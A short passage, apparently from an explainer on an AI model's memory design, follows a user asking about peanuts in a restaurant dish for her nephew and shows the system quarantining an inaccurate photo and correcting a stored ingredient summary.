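When she asks about her nephew, the assistant suggests asking the restaurant. Suppose she does, and tells the assistant that the restaurant puts crushed peanuts on every bowl. The system stores the restaurant's answer, quarantines the photo, and follows the photo's links to a summary that lists the dish as noodles and vegetables. It adds the peanuts to the summary, so the next question about lunch near the office retrieves the corrected ingredients.
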